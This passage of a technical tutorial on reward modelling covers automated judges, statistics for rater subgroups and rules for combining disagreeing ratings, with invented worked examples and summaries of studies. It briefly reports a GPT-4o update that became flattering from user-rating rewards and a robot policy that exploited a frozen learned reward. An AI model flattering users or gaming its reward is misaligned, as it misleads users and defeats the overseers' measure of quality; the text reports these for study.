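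Most writing and advice has no verifiable answer. The 2025 report on Alibaba's Qwen3 describes three kinds of reward: fixed rules, a language model that compares a response with a reference answer, and, for tasks without a reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences. For tasks without a reference answer, Kimi K2's developers used the model itself as the judge. It compared pairs of its own responses against written criteria, and the developers kept updating its judgment using tasks with verifiable answers. The judge still changes with the policy in this loop, but people write the criteria instead of judging responses.

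Developers also train on feedback from people using their products. OpenAI reported that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. These recent accounts show that human judgments remain in use, but they give far less detail than *Llama 2* about how many judgments developers collect and how often, too little detail to show whether weekly batches are still typical.

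Robotics researchers have also begun using large pretrained models to judge robot behaviour. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods. One of these, RL-VLM-F, keeps the original loop but replaces the rater with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. A reward model then learns from its comparisons. Other methods, such as RoboReward and Robometer, work across many tasks without needing a new reward model for each. RoboReward grades a finished attempt from 1 to 5, and Robometer estimates progress, success and preference together.

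The survey also tests 27 such judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ranked complete attempts well enough to select or filter them. They were less reliable at scoring each moment, which training a policy step by step requires. Their scores tended to rise as an attempt went on, whether or not the robot was getting closer to finishing, and none indicated when the camera had missed the decisive moment. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting when a robot had undone its own progress.

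Replacing raters with an automated judge saves the most work when the judge only chooses among finished attempts. Training a policy directly on the judge's scores is riskier, particularly if nobody updates the judge. Liang and colleagues cite one study, CriticHack, in which training a policy against a frozen learned reward made the robot complete its task more often but also handle the wrong object more often.

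## Summarising ratings by subgroup of raters

Two groups of raters can disagree sharply about an output even when the overall average looks ordinary. To detect this, a team has to record who gave each rating and summarise the ratings by group. The statistics are simple, but small groups, repeated ratings by one person and differences in what raters saw can produce gaps between groups that look like differences of opinion.

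### Two outputs with almost the same average

In this invented example, 100 raters score outputs X and Y from 1 to 5. Group 1 has 80 raters and group 2 has 20.

| Grade | X, group 1 | X, group 2 | Y, group 1 | Y, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 2 | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| Mean | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 95% margin | ±0.22 | ±0.44 | ±0.22 | ±0.44 |

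The pooled means are nearly equal, at 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 3.76 for X and 3.68 for Y, but group 1 rates X half a point higher and group 2 rates Y 1.6 points higher. The pooled order also depends on how many raters are recruited from each group. With equal numbers, X would average 3.1 and Y 3.65. Choosing which output the policy should learn to produce is a separate decision.

The standard deviation within each group is about 1 for both outputs. Over all 100 raters it is 1.33 for X and 1.01 for Y. The larger spread for X may be a sign that something is wrong, but individuals who disagree for reasons unrelated to their group can produce the same effect.

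The margins come from 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of raters. The margin for the gap between the groups is 1.96 × √(1/80 + 1/20), or 0.49. The gap over X is therefore 2.2 ± 0.49, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance, while the gap over Y is 0.1 ± 0.49, which could easily be due to chance. These margins assume that the raters are a random sample of their group, but people who sign up for online rating work usually aren't.

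Comparisons need win rates instead of means. Suppose the same people compare X with Y directly, and 56 of the 80 in group 1 and 3 of the 20 in group 2 choose X. The win rates for X are 70% and 15%, and the pooled rate is 59%. The usual formula for the margin of error of a percentage is unreliable for small groups, and for group 2 it gives an interval from −1% to 31%. The Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, runs from 5% to 36% for group 2 and from 59% to 79% for group 1.

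### Disagreement within and between groups

Entropy can also measure how evenly raters spread over five grades. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of raters who chose each grade. It ranges from 0 bits when everyone agrees to 2.32 bits when all five grades are equally common. Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two different raters drawn at random gave different grades.

| Measure | X | Y |
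|---|---|---|
| Entropy, all raters | 2.10 bits | 1.98 bits |
| Entropy within groups, average | 1.77 bits | 1.97 bits |
| Pairwise disagreement within group 1 | 65% | 73% |
| Pairwise disagreement within group 2 | 74% | 76% |
| Pairwise disagreement between groups | 92% | 73% |

The entropy over all raters barely separates the two outputs, because it ignores how far apart the grades are. An even split between 1 and 5 has the same entropy as an even split between 4 and 5. The drop from the first row to the second is more useful, because it shows that knowing a rater's group removes 0.33 bits of uncertainty about their rating of X but only 0.02 bits for Y. This drop is calculated in the same way as the information gain of a question, with groups in place of reward models. Pairwise disagreement leads to the same conclusion, since for Y a rater disagrees with someone from the other group about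 as often as with someone from their own.

Krippendorff's alpha covers many outputs at once:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement).

For numerical ratings, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same output. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the dataset. The example has only two outputs, which is far too few for real use, but its alpha is about 0 for all raters together, 0.05 for group 1 and 0.37 for group 2. Group 2's alpha is higher because its raters see a bigger difference between X and Y, which raises the expected disagreement. Their ratings of each output are no closer together than group 1's. A low alpha can therefore mean that raters disagree, or that the outputs hardly differ.

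*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) extended this to groups. It calculated one alpha from pairs of raters within a group and another from pairs with one rater inside the group and one outside it, then divided the first by the second. A ratio of 1 means that raters agree with outsiders as much as with one another. The ratio is hard to interpret when both alphas are close to zero, as they often are on subjective tasks. In the example, the groups rank X and Y in opposite orders, so the alpha between groups is −0.10 and the ratio has no sensible meaning. It's safer to look at the two alphas side by side.

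### Forty cells of 25 ratings

Splitting by more attributes leaves fewer ratings in each subgroup. Suppose that a team has 1,000 ratings, each from a different person, and splits them evenly by five age bands, four regions and two genders. Each of the 40 subgroups has 25 ratings, and with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error on each mean is 0.39. Even if all 40 subgroups had the same true mean, the highest and lowest observed means would typically be about 0.86 apart, so the group that appears most dissatisfied may not differ from the others.

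Shrinking pulls each cell's mean towards the overall mean, and pulls harder when the cell has less data:

shrunk mean = w × cell mean + (1 − w) × overall mean, with w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n).

τ² is the variance of the true cell means. We estimate it by subtracting the variance due to sampling, s²/n, which is 0.04, from the variance of the 40 observed means. If the observed means have a variance of 0.08, τ² is also 0.04 and w is 0.5. If the overall mean is 3.7, a cell that averages 4.3 then gets an estimate of 4.0. With 100 ratings in the cell, w would be 0.8 and the estimate 4.18.

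The shrunk means are closer to the truth on average over the 40 cells, but they can be badly wrong for a small group whose views really are unusual. For example, a cell of five people who average 2.0 has a weight of 0.17, so its shrunk mean is 3.42, which almost completely hides their objection. It's therefore worth reporting the raw mean and the number of raters next to the shrunk mean, and recruiting more people where the two means differ widely.

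### Gaps that aren't differences of opinion

The margins above are calculated as if every rating were independent. If the 25 ratings in a cell come from five people who gave five each, they give less information, because one strict person lowers five of them. The effective number is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of ratings, m is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's ratings. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the 25 ratings count as about 11 and the margin grows from 0.39 to 0.58. Resampling people rather than individual ratings gives a suitable margin without a formula. Prabhakaran and colleagues also kept each person's ratings together in their significance tests. They shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and counted how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones.

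Groups can also use the scale differently. A common correction subtracts each rater's own mean and divides by their standard deviation. If one group rates three outputs 1, 2 and 3, and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, both groups' ratings become −1, 0 and 1. This is an improvement if the first group is merely stricter, but it erases an important finding if the outputs serve that group badly, for instance because the policy misunderstands its dialect. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right. Adding a few outputs whose quality nobody disputes can help, since a strict group will rate those lower too. A separate problem is that dividing by the standard deviation makes a rater with weak preferences count as much as one with strong preferences.

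Finally, the groups may have judged different outputs. If older people mostly ask a chatbot about travel and younger people mostly ask it for help with code, the gap between their mean ratings partly reflects how much better the chatbot is at one task than the other. A team can address this by having both groups rate some of the same outputs, or by comparing the groups topic by topic and giving each topic the same weight in both. The same problem arises when a team recruits a new group in a later round, because the policy has changed by then.

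### Safety ratings from balanced groups

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, avoided the last problem in one part of their data, DICES-350, by having 123 Americans all judge the same 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. In these conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and race, and dropped 19 people for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. A larger part, DICES-990, has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India.

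In DICES-350, a rater's overall judgment was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any safety question. Of the 36,400 overall judgments, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The majority label differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations. The expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. A majority vote over a diverse group evidently can't replace an expert who applies a written policy, though this disagreement doesn't mean the crowd is wrong about what it finds harmful.

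Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) give an example from this data in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. A user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points. The researchers could choose from hundreds of conversations, so the example is better as an illustration than as proof.

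Prabhakaran and colleagues were more cautious in their tests over all 350 conversations. They tested 20 groups, defined by age, gender, race, and race combined with gender, on three statistics each. Of these 60 results, 17 passed the usual 5% threshold. Chance alone would produce about six passes, rather than three, because their test counts only the shuffled values on the side where the real one fell. They also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. With 60 tests, a lone finding needs a p-value below about 0.0008. Two results survived the correction: White men agreed with one another more than with outsiders, and Latine women agreed with outsiders more than chance would predict.

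The choice of measure can reverse a result. White raters agreed with one another less than almost any other racial group when agreement was measured by alpha (0.145), while Latine raters agreed most (0.215). But Aroyo and colleagues found that White raters agreed most when agreement was measured by the share of raters who gave the most popular answer. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. People who mostly give the same answer will often match, and alpha discounts those matches.

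Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed D3, in which 4,309 people from eight world regions rated the offensiveness of social media posts. With more people, far more differences remained significant after the correction, but they were still small. In Western Europe, for example, alpha was 0.135 within the group and 0.111 with outsiders. The researchers also recommend giving priority to raters who gave their gender as "other", because that group had the second-highest ratio in the study. But the group had only 41 people, and the published table shows that its result was not significant after the correction.

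Careless filtering of raters can remove the differences a team wants to measure. When Homan and colleagues cleaned a larger version of the DICES data, they treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one warning sign, but they checked each flagged rater's answers by hand before excluding anyone. Applying this rule automatically to output X would flag most of group 2.

### Ratings from people who write their own prompts

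For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people rate replies in their own conversations instead of a shared set of outputs, to find out what they wanted from those conversations. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses on age, gender and ethnicity. In late 2023, each person held up to six conversations on topics of their choice, and up to four of 21 language models replied to each opening message. People rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people wouldn't anchor on earlier scores. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies.

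In a survey beforehand, average agreement that factual, fluent and helpful answers are important was between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. People disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values. The average was 54 and the standard deviation was 26, so the average alone is a poor summary of their views.

The ranking of the 21 models by people's choices changed with the sample. Among Americans, PaLM 2 fell four places from its overall rank. A small Llama model fell seven places among people from Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven places among people from Africa. The top ten also changed order between random samples of 100 people, so some of these regional differences are probably noise. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial subjects but poorly when people could ask about anything.

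Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Groups of 10 or 20 picked worse models than groups of 100, and all-male groups tended to pick models that suited other people less well. In the American sample, even the most popular model was the first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three other randomly chosen models.

PRISM can't fully separate differences in taste from differences in topic. But it found that people with different backgrounds often ask nearly the same question, and that their ratings still differ when they do. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked some version of "Does God exist?"

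### Denser ratings of open-ended answers

More recent work has collected many ratings per output without organising them by group. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and had 25 people judge each response or pair of responses. This produced 18,750 ratings of single responses and 12,500 comparisons. The entropy of the comparisons was mostly high, meaning that people often disagreed about which answer was better.

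The researchers then compared six leading reward models' scores with the average human rating. The models matched it clearly less well on responses that people disagreed about and on responses of similar average quality. They conclude that reward models handle contested cases badly, but part of the drop is statistical. Correlation falls when the outputs being compared are more alike, and an average over 25 people who disagree is less precise. The data is suited to studying how much individuals differ, but DICES and PRISM are better for studying whether groups differ.

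### Predicting the ratings of people who weren't asked

Two groups of raters can have clearly different mean ratings even when group membership explains little about any one person's ratings. Suppose two groups of equal size have means 0.4 apart and standard deviations of 1. With a few hundred raters, the gap is easy to detect. But group membership accounts for only 4% of the variation in ratings, and a random member of the higher group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group only about 61% of the time.

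This limits models that try to fill in missing ratings. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes one for offensive comments, where the people a comment targets may be a small minority of the raters. One language model predicts which groups a comment might harm. Another predicts a rater's score from 0 to 4, given the comment and a short description of the rater. Combining them gives an estimate of how members of the targeted group would rate the comment. The table shows the second model's average error.

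| Information about the rater | One person's rating | Average rating of a comment | Variance between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| Demographics | 0.79 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Survey on online experience and opinions | 0.79 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Adding seven demographic attributes to the text reduced the error in predicting individual ratings by about 10%, and so did adding answers to a short survey with no questions about identity. Adding race alone gave no improvement. The most useful single question was whether the rater thinks toxic comments are a problem. For members of the targeted group, the error in predicting the average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. The model that names the targets is a weak point, since it got the full list right for only 58 of 100 comments.

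A person's past ratings predict their future ratings better than their demographics do. Fleisig and colleagues cite an earlier system by Gordon and colleagues that had an error of 0.81 on the same data when given demographics, and 0.61 when it could also link each person's ratings together. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with large language models. Training them on raters' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve their predictions, but training them on a person's own ratings improved predictions by a relatively large amount.

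Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tried to make better use of demographics with a network made of several parts, called experts. For each prediction, a gate uses the text, the rater and the rater's demographics to choose two or three experts. On a large set of toxic comments, this network had the lowest error in every demographic group. On DICES, where demographics predict little, a fine-tuned Llama model did better. In four of the five datasets, 85% to 92% of the raters overlapped between training and testing, so the tests measure accuracy on new texts more than on new people. They give little evidence about accuracy for a group missing entirely from the training data.

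To fill such gaps, Xu and colleagues also had a language model answer as people with given demographics, and found that its ratings matched human ones moderately well. *SimBench* (2025) includes DICES-990 among its tests of how closely language models can simulate people. Another approach is to ask the available raters how members of the missing group would answer, which *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) calls vicarious annotation. Both methods produce guesses about the group, which can repeat any stereotypes present in the model or among the raters.

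A team that applies a group's mean rating to each member is stereotyping them, even if the estimate of the mean is accurate. Group 2 gave output X an average of 2.0, but 6 of its 20 raters gave it a 3 or a 4. Partly for this reason, Fleisig and colleagues predict the variance within the targeted group as well as the mean. They warn that their model is no replacement for recruiting more varied raters, and suggest using its predictions to find the texts on which a particular community's own judgment is most needed.

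## Combining subgroups that disagree into a training reward

A policy trained on a single reward needs one number for each output, so a team whose raters disagree has to decide how much weight to give each group. Fitting one reward model to everyone's answers is still a choice about weights, because it gives larger groups more influence. When the answers are comparisons, the fitted model can also rank an output above one that most raters prefer.

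### Seven rules applied to X and Y

In the previous section's invented example, the 80 raters in group 1 gave output X an average rating of 4.2 and output Y 3.7, while the 20 raters in group 2 gave X 2.0 and Y 3.6. Whether X or Y gets the higher reward depends on the aggregation rule.

| Rule | X | Y | Output favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all ratings | 3.76 | 3.68 | X |
| Majority vote (most common grade) | 5 | 4 | X |
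| Equal weight per group | 3.10 | 3.65 | Y |
| Worst-off group | 2.0 | 3.6 | Y |
| Jury of nine from group 1 and three from group 2 | 3.65 | 3.68 | Y |
| Separate rewards | 4.2 and 2.0 | 3.7 and 3.6 | X for group 1, Y for group 2 |
| Predicted distribution (mean minus one standard deviation) | 2.43 | 2.67 | Y |

Pooling is simple and gives every rater the same influence, but the result depends on which raters are recruited. A large group's mild preference can also outweigh a small group's strong one.

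Majority vote also discards the size of the majority. When the same 100 people compared X with Y, 59 chose X. A reward model trained on all 100 answers learns a gap of 0.36, which corresponds to a 59% chance of preferring X. One trained on the majority label learns from X's win as if all 100 had chosen X.

Giving each group equal weight removes the effect of how many raters were recruited from each. Each rater in group 2 then counts four times as much as one in group 1, which makes the estimate as noisy as if there were 64 raters instead of 100. The result also depends on how the team defines the groups. If it split group 1 into four age bands of 20 people with the same average ratings, group 2's weight would fall back to a fifth and X would win.

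The worst-off rule scores an output by the group that likes it least. It protects small groups from outputs they find very bad, but it ignores how much everyone else gains. It is also sensitive to noise, since the lowest average among many small groups is often low by chance.

Training a separate reward model for each group preserves their different judgments. If the policy knows which group a user belongs to, it can give X to group 1 and Y to group 2, for an average rating of 4.08 instead of 3.76. This works well for tone or length, but not for a decision that must be the same for everyone, such as whether to answer a dangerous request. Each reward model also has less data to train on.

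A predicted distribution gives both the average rating of an output and how much its ratings vary. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average favours Y because raters disagree less about it. Subtracting a quarter of a standard deviation is enough to give the two outputs equal scores. This rule needs no group labels, but it penalises any disagreement, including harmless differences in taste.

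### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) lets developers choose whose views a classifier should represent. A developer specifies the make-up of a jury, and a model predicts how each juror would rate a comment. These predictions could also serve as a reward for a policy.

The method also finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. With ten jurors from group 1 and two from group 2, X leads Y by 3.83 to 3.68. Replacing one juror from group 1 with one from group 2 puts Y ahead, as in the table. When replacing one of twelve jurors changes the result, there is reason to discuss the jury's composition openly.

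In a test on toxic comments, the chosen juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the training data implied. This changed the classification of 14% of the comments, but the test didn't establish which jury composition is right. The model also predicted individual jurors' ratings better than one trained on aggregated labels, with an average error of 0.62 points instead of 1.05. This was partly because a model that gives everyone the same prediction can't match people who disagree.

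### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turns the worst-off rule into a training method that doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group.

1. The team chooses a number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's comparisons.
3. Each reward model trains on the comparisons of its assigned raters. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the groups settle.
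4. During policy training, the method repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

The researchers also proved that pooling serves a group worse the more its preferences differ from the others' and the smaller its share of the data. For example, when comparing X and Y, group 1 chooses X 70% of the time and group 2 chooses it 15% of the time. The pooled rate of 59% is 11 points from group 1's rate but 44 points from group 2's.

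They then used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters and trained a single reward model on both. With equal numbers of raters, the model correctly predicted one group's choices 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the first group and 42% for the second, so the model was wrong about the smaller group's choices more often than it was right.

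The evidence for the full method is weaker. In a small test with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A policy trained on the pooled reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the MaxMin policy wrote positive, short ones. These preferences are compatible, so the test doesn't show what happens when helping one group harms the other.

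With a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and three pairs of groups, the MaxMin policy beat the starting model 55% to 60% of the time by the smaller group's standards. Policies trained on data with a ten-to-one split won only 45% or 46% of the time. But the MaxMin method learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fairer comparison is with pooled training on equal numbers, which won 52% to 54% of the time. The remaining advantage was 2 to 8 points on only 50 prompts, so much of it could be chance. Most of the benefit may come from balancing the data, which is much simpler.

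Finding the worst-off group requires rewards on a common scale, but comparisons don't determine the zero point of each group's rewards. A team can address this by having every group rate a few of the same outputs or by measuring each group's gain over the starting policy, and the choice affects which group counts as worst-off.

### Why pooled comparisons follow a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how the Bradley–Terry model combines comparisons from people who disagree. It ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an output wins against the alternatives. They proved this under three conditions:

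- Raters are equally likely to see any pair of outputs.
- The team has unlimited comparisons.
- The reward model can give each output any score, with or without a penalty on large rewards.

Suppose that 60% of raters rank three outputs A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60% to 40% and beats C by the same margin, while everyone prefers B to C. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the average number of wins per rater is:

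- A: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- B: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4
- C: 0.4 + 0 = 0.4

The reward model therefore ranks B first, even though 60% of raters prefer A to B. With C's reward set at 0, the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, so the model predicts that 42% of raters will prefer A to B.

A team looking for a compromise might choose B deliberately, because B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. But a team that thinks it is training on majority preferences should know that the fit can contradict those preferences.

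The Borda count can also differ from average benefit, because a comparison doesn't show how much someone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, but a few users need that information badly. Each comparison counts equally, however strong the preference behind it, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

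More comparisons can't solve this problem. Suppose that in one population, half of the raters gain 3 points from an answer and the other half lose 1. In another, half gain 1 and half lose 3. The average effect is +1 in the first population and −1 in the second, but raters split 50–50 in both, so no method can distinguish them from comparisons alone. Fitting ratings by squared error recovers the average, provided people use the rating scale in the same way.

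Pooling is harmless when raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, because the Bradley–Terry ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. Errors from ordinary carelessness may nearly meet this condition, but outputs that divide the raters, such as X, violate it.

Raters can also manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. In the example, some of the raters who favour A could claim to prefer C to B. Each such answer moves a win from B to C, even though everyone ranks C below B, and A takes first place if slightly more than a third of A's supporters do this. Paid raters may have little reason to try this, but an organised group giving feedback on a public product might.

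A team can use a different voting rule without collecting new data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the share of raters who prefer each output in a pair is enough to apply several other rules. One of these, Copeland's rule, ranks each output by how many others it beats by a majority, minus how many beat it. Copeland's rule puts A first in the example, but it needs predictions for each pair and can produce ties when majority preferences form a cycle.

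### How a ranking can reverse between rounds

In a training loop, the current policy generates the alternatives that raters compare, so pairs don't stay equally common. If the policy stops producing C, raters can compare only A and B. A then beats B by 60% to 40% and takes first place from it, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

Training can cause this change by itself. Suppose the starting policy produces A, B and C equally often, and the team trains it on the rewards above with a KL penalty of β = 1. The policy that maximizes this objective produces A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%. If the team draws random pairs of different outputs from this policy for the second round, two-thirds of the pairs compare A with B, up from one-third in the first round.

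A reward model fitted only to the new comparisons scores A at 1.70, B at 1.51 and C at 0, so A is now ahead. If the team retrains from the original policy, the next policy produces A 50% of the time and B 41%. Fitting the reward model to equal numbers of comparisons from both rounds gives A and B almost equal scores.

Someone looking only at the rewards might conclude that raters had changed their minds. The shares for each pair would show that they hadn't, since A still beats B by 60% to 40%. Comparing every round's outputs with the same reference outputs also keeps the alternatives more stable. The choice of reference outputs still affects the ranking, but those outputs no longer change with the policy.

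### Predicting a distribution instead of one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of rewards for each output. In one version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If a rater prefers A to B, the loss is

−log Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. With a gap of 1 between the means, the model predicts that 76% of raters will prefer A if both standard deviations are 1, but only 64% if both are 2. Another version predicts a probability for each of ten possible rewards.

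The predicted spread is meant to represent differences between raters, so it should remain no matter how much data the team collects. But disagreement within an ensemble mostly reflects a lack of data.

The researchers tested the method on comparisons of chatbot responses, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data so that the type of prompt wouldn't reveal which standard applied. The reward models then scored 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

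| Reward model trained on both kinds of comparison | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible rewards | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

To score responses cautiously, the researchers gave each one a score near the bottom of its predicted range, at the 1st percentile. Without this step, predicting a distribution made the reward models worse. They didn't train a policy on the cautious scores, so the results don't show whether a policy would learn to exploit them.

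In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead studied natural disagreement, using individual raters' answers from two sets of comparisons. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters disagreed about which response was better, with at least one expressing more than a slight preference, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The original HelpSteer2 release had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

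Ordinary reward models scored the disputed pairs much like the agreed ones. For example, one model trained on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings gave an average reward gap between the two answers of 1.57 when raters agreed and 1.22 when they didn't. Training on such rewards pushes a policy towards one side of a dispute nearly as strongly as towards an answer that everyone prefers.

The researchers then tested whether reward models could identify pairs on which raters had strong, opposing preferences. Each score below is the chance that a model ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random other pair. Guessing would score 0.5. For the ordinary models, the researchers treated a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement.

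| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 0.615 | 0.582 |

Training on every label instead of the majority label didn't help the ordinary models. The new loss did better partly because it uses ties and the strength of each preference, which the earlier loss ignores. A version that predicted the share of raters giving each grade reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These scores are modest. They may be good enough to choose which pairs to send to extra raters, but not to decide automatically which outputs are controversial.

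### When several answers are acceptable

Some disagreements arise only because the question forces raters to choose one response. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to accept or reject responses to questions about local life. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses and three raters. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so keeping only the most popular one would discard others that most raters accepted.

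The researchers interpret this as evidence of different but valid cultural perspectives, but the 79% figure only weakly supports that claim. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would still have left about 80% of prompts with two or more majority-supported responses. The written reasons are better evidence. For example, on the question of whether a private company should use Malay, all three participants accepted practical business advice, and two also accepted a response about national identity.

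The study is still a useful warning about labels that record only a single winner. It didn't include training a reward model, so it doesn't show how much of this information training would lose. A reward model can give two good responses similar scores, and a policy with a strong enough KL penalty will keep producing both.

### What happens when training keeps every rating

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested rules for aggregating ratings by training models on the aggregated ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to prompts about gender. Each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters. They trained seven language models with DPO on five versions of the toxicity ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' outputs.

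| How the training data handled disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Used one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Kept only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than taking the majority vote. The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The amount of data may explain part of the result, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings and raters fully agreed on only about 15% of the responses. But the number of labels is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because averaging, like majority vote, produces one label per response, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Averaging preserves a lone strong objection that a majority vote would remove.

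The test measured toxicity only by GPT-4o-mini's standard, so it doesn't show whether the rule that reduced toxicity most also served each group best.

A second experiment trained models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's, by 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or White raters' instead of Black raters', raised scores for emotional awareness by about 5 points. These differences are small but statistically significant, so the choice of raters did affect the models. They don't show that one group's feedback is better, because the judge's idea of emotional awareness may be closer to some groups' than to others'.

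### Telling error from disagreement

Some disagreement is error, and a team should average it out. If five raters each have an 80% chance of answering a factual question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Keeping the minority's labels here trains the reward model to assign some reward to wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in 50 disputed pairs from each of their datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. A pair could have several causes. Mistakes in a response, such as invented facts, contributed to 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters may have missed these mistakes or thought them minor. Differences in length were a more common cause, at 38% and 44%. Most of these disputes therefore seem to involve taste or an unclear request, although the samples are small.

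Asking each rater the same question twice helps separate error from stable disagreement. Suppose that raters repeat their answer 80% of the time, close to the 79% that Lyu and colleagues found with their plain interface. If each rater has a fixed preference and sometimes answers wrongly by accident, this implies an error rate of about 11%. Two raters with the same preference should then also agree 80% of the time. If different raters agree only 60% of the time, accidental errors can't explain the difference. Under the same assumptions, their true preferences are split about 79% to 21%.

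The same correction applies to the comparisons of X and Y. With an error rate of 11% in both groups, the observed shares choosing X, 70% and 15%, imply true shares of about 76% and 5%. Random errors push both shares towards 50%, so here they make the gap between the groups look smaller and are not a reason to dismiss it.

Repeated items should be far enough apart that raters don't remember their first answers, and there should be enough of them to estimate each group's error rate separately. Repeats won't reveal a mistake that a rater makes consistently, such as choosing a response with the wrong date because it sounds confident.

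## Biased feedback, and raters whose judgments change between rounds

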